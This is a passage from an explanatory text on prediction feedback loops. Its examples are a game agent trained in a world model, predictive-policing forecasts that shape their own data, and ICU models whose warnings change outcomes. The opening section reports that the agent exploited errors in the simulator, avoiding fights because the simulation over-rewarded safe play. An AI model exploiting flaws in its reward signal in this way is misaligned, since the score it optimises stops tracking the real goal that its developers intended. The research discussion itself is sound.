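In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained an agent entirely in a world model, using rollouts of 1,400 steps, far longer than usual. Kieto constantly checked the agent against the real environment, a computer game between two teams of five heroes in which it controlled one team. At first, the agent's wins in real games from one side of the map repeatedly rose to about 30 in 60, then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates.

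None of Kieto's measurements inside the simulation tracked the collapse. The correlation between simulated reward and real wins was only 0.23. In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The agent was learning to avoid fights because the simulation rewarded safe play too much.

The world model had looked accurate on the games it learned from, but on the agent's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as there really were. After training on the agent's recent games, it predicted 1.16 times as many. To measure how this update affected the agent's play, Kieto trained the same starting policy in the old and the updated world model, keeping each model fixed. The agent trained in the old model won 49.0% of its real games, and the agent trained in the updated model won 58.2%.

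The full system updated the world model continuously and penalised the policy for moving away from the version that had won the most real games so far. Its best agent won 421 of 600 real games, or 70.2%, up from 33.7% before the continuous updates began.

All these wins came from the more favourable side of the map. The agent never won from the other side, but neither did the game's standard opponent when it played against itself. The main training runs were not repeated with different random seeds. The system also played about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the agent, so the experiment doesn't show that a world model saves real trials.

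Some errors in the updated world model also seem to have affected how the agent played. Simulated heroes died less than half as often as they should have, and in real games the agent took too many risks and lost 3.3 heroes for every one it killed. Kieto presents this link as an inference, which could be tested by making the simulated fights deadlier and retraining the agent.

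## Crime and hospital predictions that shape the data they are retrained on

A game-playing agent can correct a bad estimate by playing more games, but police forces and hospitals may not correct a bad forecast by collecting more data, because acting on the forecast changes what they collect. If police never patrol a street, they find no crime there, and the data for the next forecast contain no evidence that the street needed a patrol. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients whom a model expects to die, nobody learns whether it would have saved them.

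### Drug crime in Oakland

Police record crimes that people report and crimes that officers find, and officers find crime where they patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, therefore argue that forecasts based on police records predict future policing rather than future crime. They compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimated drug use based on a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas around them, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

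They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor of crime-forecasting software. The algorithm flags the places where recent records suggest the most crime. If police had followed its forecasts throughout 2011, Black residents would have experienced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents.

So far, the forecasts only repeat a bias in the records. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that targeted patrols raise recorded crime by 20% wherever they go and added the extra crimes to the data used for later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted and other places then grew much larger than in the original run. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real city.

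PredPol told the news site Mic that it does not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). This is a reasonable objection to applying the Oakland result to PredPol's customers. Records of car theft depend much less on patrols than records of drug crimes do, because owners usually report stolen cars whether or not police patrol the street.

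### Two districts with almost the same crime rate

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that a feedback loop can go wrong even when officers record crime without bias. In its model, one officer visits one of two districts each day. The officer chooses the district by drawing a ball from an urn, which holds one ball for every recorded crime, coloured by district. The officer then puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime during the visit, they add another ball of the same colour.

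If the districts have equal crime rates, the split of patrols settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the officer is certain to end up going only to the second.

How fast this happens depends on how long the software keeps old records. Call the districts North (10%) and South (11%), and suppose that police make 1,000 patrols per round and start with 100 records from each district. South has 52.4% of the crime. On average, its share of the next round's patrols develops like this:

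| Rounds completed | Forecast uses only the latest round | Forecast uses all records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 5 | 61.7% | 52.7% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 53.9% |
| 20 | 87.1% | 55.3% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 57.3% |

In the first round, both districts get 500 patrols, which find 50 crimes in North and 55 in South. Those records give exactly the right split. But South then gets more patrols and also has more crime per patrol, so the next records exaggerate the difference. Each round multiplies the ratio of South's patrols to North's by 1.1.

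Keeping all the records slows the drift, as it did in the text and image loops, but doesn't stop it, because the error is always in the same direction. South's share would still not reach 90% until police had recorded trillions of crimes there, so the theorem's certain outcome matters in practice mainly for software that discards old records. Ensign and colleagues modelled this by giving each ball in their urn a 1% chance of being removed after every round. They simulated the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, where the one with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urns moved towards sending every patrol there.

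Reports from residents also make a large difference. If these reports get the same weight as crimes that patrols find, and residents report at the true crime rate, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives South a final share of 53.6%, which is only about one percentage point too high.

### Giving less weight to what patrols find

The proposed correction randomly discards some records of the crimes that patrols find, with a probability equal to the district's share of the patrols. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10%, and police send 900 patrols to North and 100 to South. They find 90 crimes in North and 10 in South. Keeping 10% of North's records and 90% of South's leaves nine from each, which correctly shows equal crime. Dividing each count by the district's share of patrols has the same effect without discarding data, since 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 are both 100. Residents' reports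 don't need this correction, because they don't depend on where the patrols went.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulations, each covering one year. Without the correction, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the true split. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the true split.

The correction can't recover crimes in a district that gets no patrols, because there are no records to reweight. The simulation avoided this problem by choosing each day's district at random, in proportion to predicted crime. A police force that always patrols the places with the highest forecasts would not avoid it. The correction also assumes that a patrol is equally likely to record a given offence in either district. If officers in North stop twice as many people per patrol, North may still appear to have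 more crime after the correction. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail when records don't track true crime rates.

All these results come from proofs and simulations. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. It also describes a study by PredPol's founders, using data from Los Angeles, which found that people of colour were arrested at about the same overall rate whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. But human analysts often work from the same police records, so both methods could repeat the same bias. A more direct test would compare a police force's records with an independent measure, such as a survey of crime victims, over several rounds of retraining the software.

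### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In hospitals, acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. Suppose that 40% of patients with a certain warning sign deteriorate under ordinary care, compared with 10% of other patients. A model learns this and warns doctors about patients with the sign, who are then treated early, and only 10% of them deteriorate. In the new records, patients with the sign deteriorate no more often than others, so a model trained on those records gives no warning. Doctors return to ordinary care, and the risk goes back to 40%.

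One example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the fall doesn't happen, an ordinary evaluation counts the warning as a false alarm. Warnings that help doctors prevent harm can therefore make the model look less accurate.

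*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, a 2023 simulation study by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, estimated how much this damages later models. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. They measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome for whom the model gives no warning, with the model set to catch 90% of the patients with the outcome.

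| Simulated use | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retrain a model of death once, after doctors have acted on it | Loses 9% to 39% specificity |
| Build a model of death after doctors have used a model of kidney injury | Loses 8% to 15% specificity |
| Use both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If specificity fell from 80% to 60%, false alarms per 1,000 survivors would rise from 200 to 400. The second row shows that the damage can spread to a model that nobody has used. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records no longer show how dangerous the early signs of kidney injury are without treatment.

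Vaid and colleagues used real admissions but simulated the models' effects on treatment. They note that hospitals rarely know in advance how well doctors will follow a model or how much that will help. The researchers found no updating method that worked in every case.

Some deployed models have become unreliable. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) mentions a hospital that temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19. But the pandemic changed the patients, so this is not evidence that the alerts' own effects had made them unreliable.

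### Forecasts that come true because doctors act on them

The loop is more dangerous when doctors give less treatment to patients with a poor forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it would help most.

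Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours. The figures below are invented to show the effect:

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates patients, is here the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. With twenty more deaths, the model's AUC improves because the groups now differ more.

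A rise in AUC can also accompany a benefit, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which changes are harmful when the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. For example, if it treated no one before and now gives a helpful treatment to high-risk patients, the AUC falls as those patients get better. A manager who withdrew the model because its AUC fell would be withdrawing a model that helps patients.

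A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often events happen, so that, for example, events given a 50% chance happen half the time. A calibration check would at first reveal the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survive. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, its forecast falls to 30% and it is calibrated again. Nobody with a fast-growing tumour in those records received radiotherapy, so the records contain no evidence that the treatment would help.

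Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0% survival for such patients. ECMO might improve enough to save many of these patients, but the hospital could never learn this from its own records.

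The evidence that could correct a crime or hospital prediction model does not exist, just as a fixed dataset has no outcomes for untried actions. Collecting more records under the same policy won't supply it. The image classifiers had a few true labels, though many guessed ones could outweigh them.

### When retraining settles

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They ask when repeated retraining leads to a stable model, one that further retraining would leave unchanged.

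Suppose that the risk for one group of patients is 40% without early treatment. The higher the forecast, the more of them doctors treat, and each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by *s* points. Retraining replaces the forecast with the risk in the latest records:

new forecast = 40% − *s* × old forecast.

If *s* is 0.5, the forecasts run 40%, 20%, 30%, 25%, 27.5% and so on, and settle at 26.7%. If *s* is 1.5, a forecast of 40% leads to enough treatment to remove the risk, so the next forecast is 0%. Doctors then treat nobody, so the forecast returns to 40% and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

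The general theorem says that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, which limits how far their distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. This movement is measured as the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how sharply the loss must rise as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

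Retraining two different models, each on the data it causes, multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining moves the models toward the same point wherever they start. A sharply curved loss helps because a small change in the data then moves the best parameters only a little. In the hospital example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε equals *s*, so the theorem requires *s* to be below 1.

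*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes this limit when some of the data don't respond to the model. If at least half the data don't respond in every round, the sensitivity can be twice as high. But Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of their conditions is missing, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise says that there is then no guarantee that it will settle. Most neural networks therefore lack this guarantee, because their losses are generally not strongly convex.

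### Why a stable model can be a poor guide

The stable forecast of 26.7% is accurate, but only for patients whose doctors respond to it in the usual way. Without early treatment, the risk is still 40%. A doctor who mistakes the forecast for the risk without early treatment might decide that treatment isn't worthwhile.

A bank can make the opposite mistake. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group's risk is 10% at the lowest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual risk through higher interest. Retraining raises the forecast from 10% to 15%, then 17.5%, and eventually 20%. One in five borrowers then defaults, as predicted, but half of that risk comes from the bank's response to its own forecast.

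*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommendation system with the same problem. Its decisions made a positive outcome 20% more or less likely, and the retrained model learned to predict those outcomes instead of what users liked. After about 10,000 steps, its estimates of users' real interests had settled at roughly 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for another.

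Stability also doesn't guarantee the lowest prediction error. In a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, it is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the miscalibration adds.

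Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and error-minimising models are close together when the data are not very sensitive to the model's predictions and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), however, constructs a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error on the data it causes. This happens when the sensitivity is between half the theorem's limit and the full limit.

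The model with the lowest prediction error may not be the best one for a hospital. When a patient is certain to die, the outcome is easy to predict. To choose a treatment, doctors need to know how the outcome would differ with and without it, and prediction error doesn't measure that.

### Random checks and what they cost

A hospital can test whether a model helps by running a cluster-randomised trial, in which it gives the model to randomly chosen wards or doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, in a 2023 preprint, call this the best experiment because a difference in outcomes before and after deployment may come from other changes in care.

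Such a trial tests whether the model is useful, but keeping the model accurate through later retraining requires a continuing supply of data from patients whose care it didn't influence. One option is to withhold its warnings for a small random group. In the warning sign example, suppose a hospital withholds warnings for 50 of 1,000 high-risk patients. About 20 of the 50 will deteriorate, 15 more than with early treatment. The hospital learns that the risk under ordinary care is about 40%, but with so few patients, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would require exposing four times as many patients to harm.

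Withholding the warnings is hard to defend if doctors have good evidence that they save lives. If doctors don't know whether the warnings help, a trial may be more responsible than using an untested model on every patient. A hospital that can't introduce a model everywhere at once could also choose at random which wards get it first. For a treatment such as ECMO, the check would instead involve offering it to some patients whom the model would exclude.

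Police could send some patrols to districts at random. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who chose districts this way would eventually learn their true crime rates. But distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 11% with reasonable confidence would take about 7,500 patrols in each district. Those patrols would be unavailable elsewhere, and they would subject residents to extra police attention, which Lum and Isaac link to worse mental and physical health.

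Recording each use of a model takes fewer resources. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the patients affected by predictions. Developers could then avoid treating those patients' outcomes as the result of ordinary care. But deleting those patients' records would create a new problem, because the remaining high-risk patients would be the ones the model had missed or whose doctors had ignored its predictions.

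Developers can also predict a patient's outcome separately under each treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this approach, ideally with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, developers have to assume they have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They also need data on similar patients who received different treatments, which the hospital in the radiotherapy example no longer has.

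There is little evidence that hospitals routinely make such checks. Balcarcel and colleagues say that randomised trials can be expensive, impractical, unethical, or so slow that the model is out of date when the results arrive. They also say guidance on updating models is scarce, and give no figures for how many hospitals keep a group of patients outside a model's influence. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, does not require developers to report how treatment prompted by a model might change its later performance. The 2023 preprint found that the monitoring plans of American and European medicines regulators focused mainly on predictive accuracy, which improved in the radiotherapy example as more patients died.
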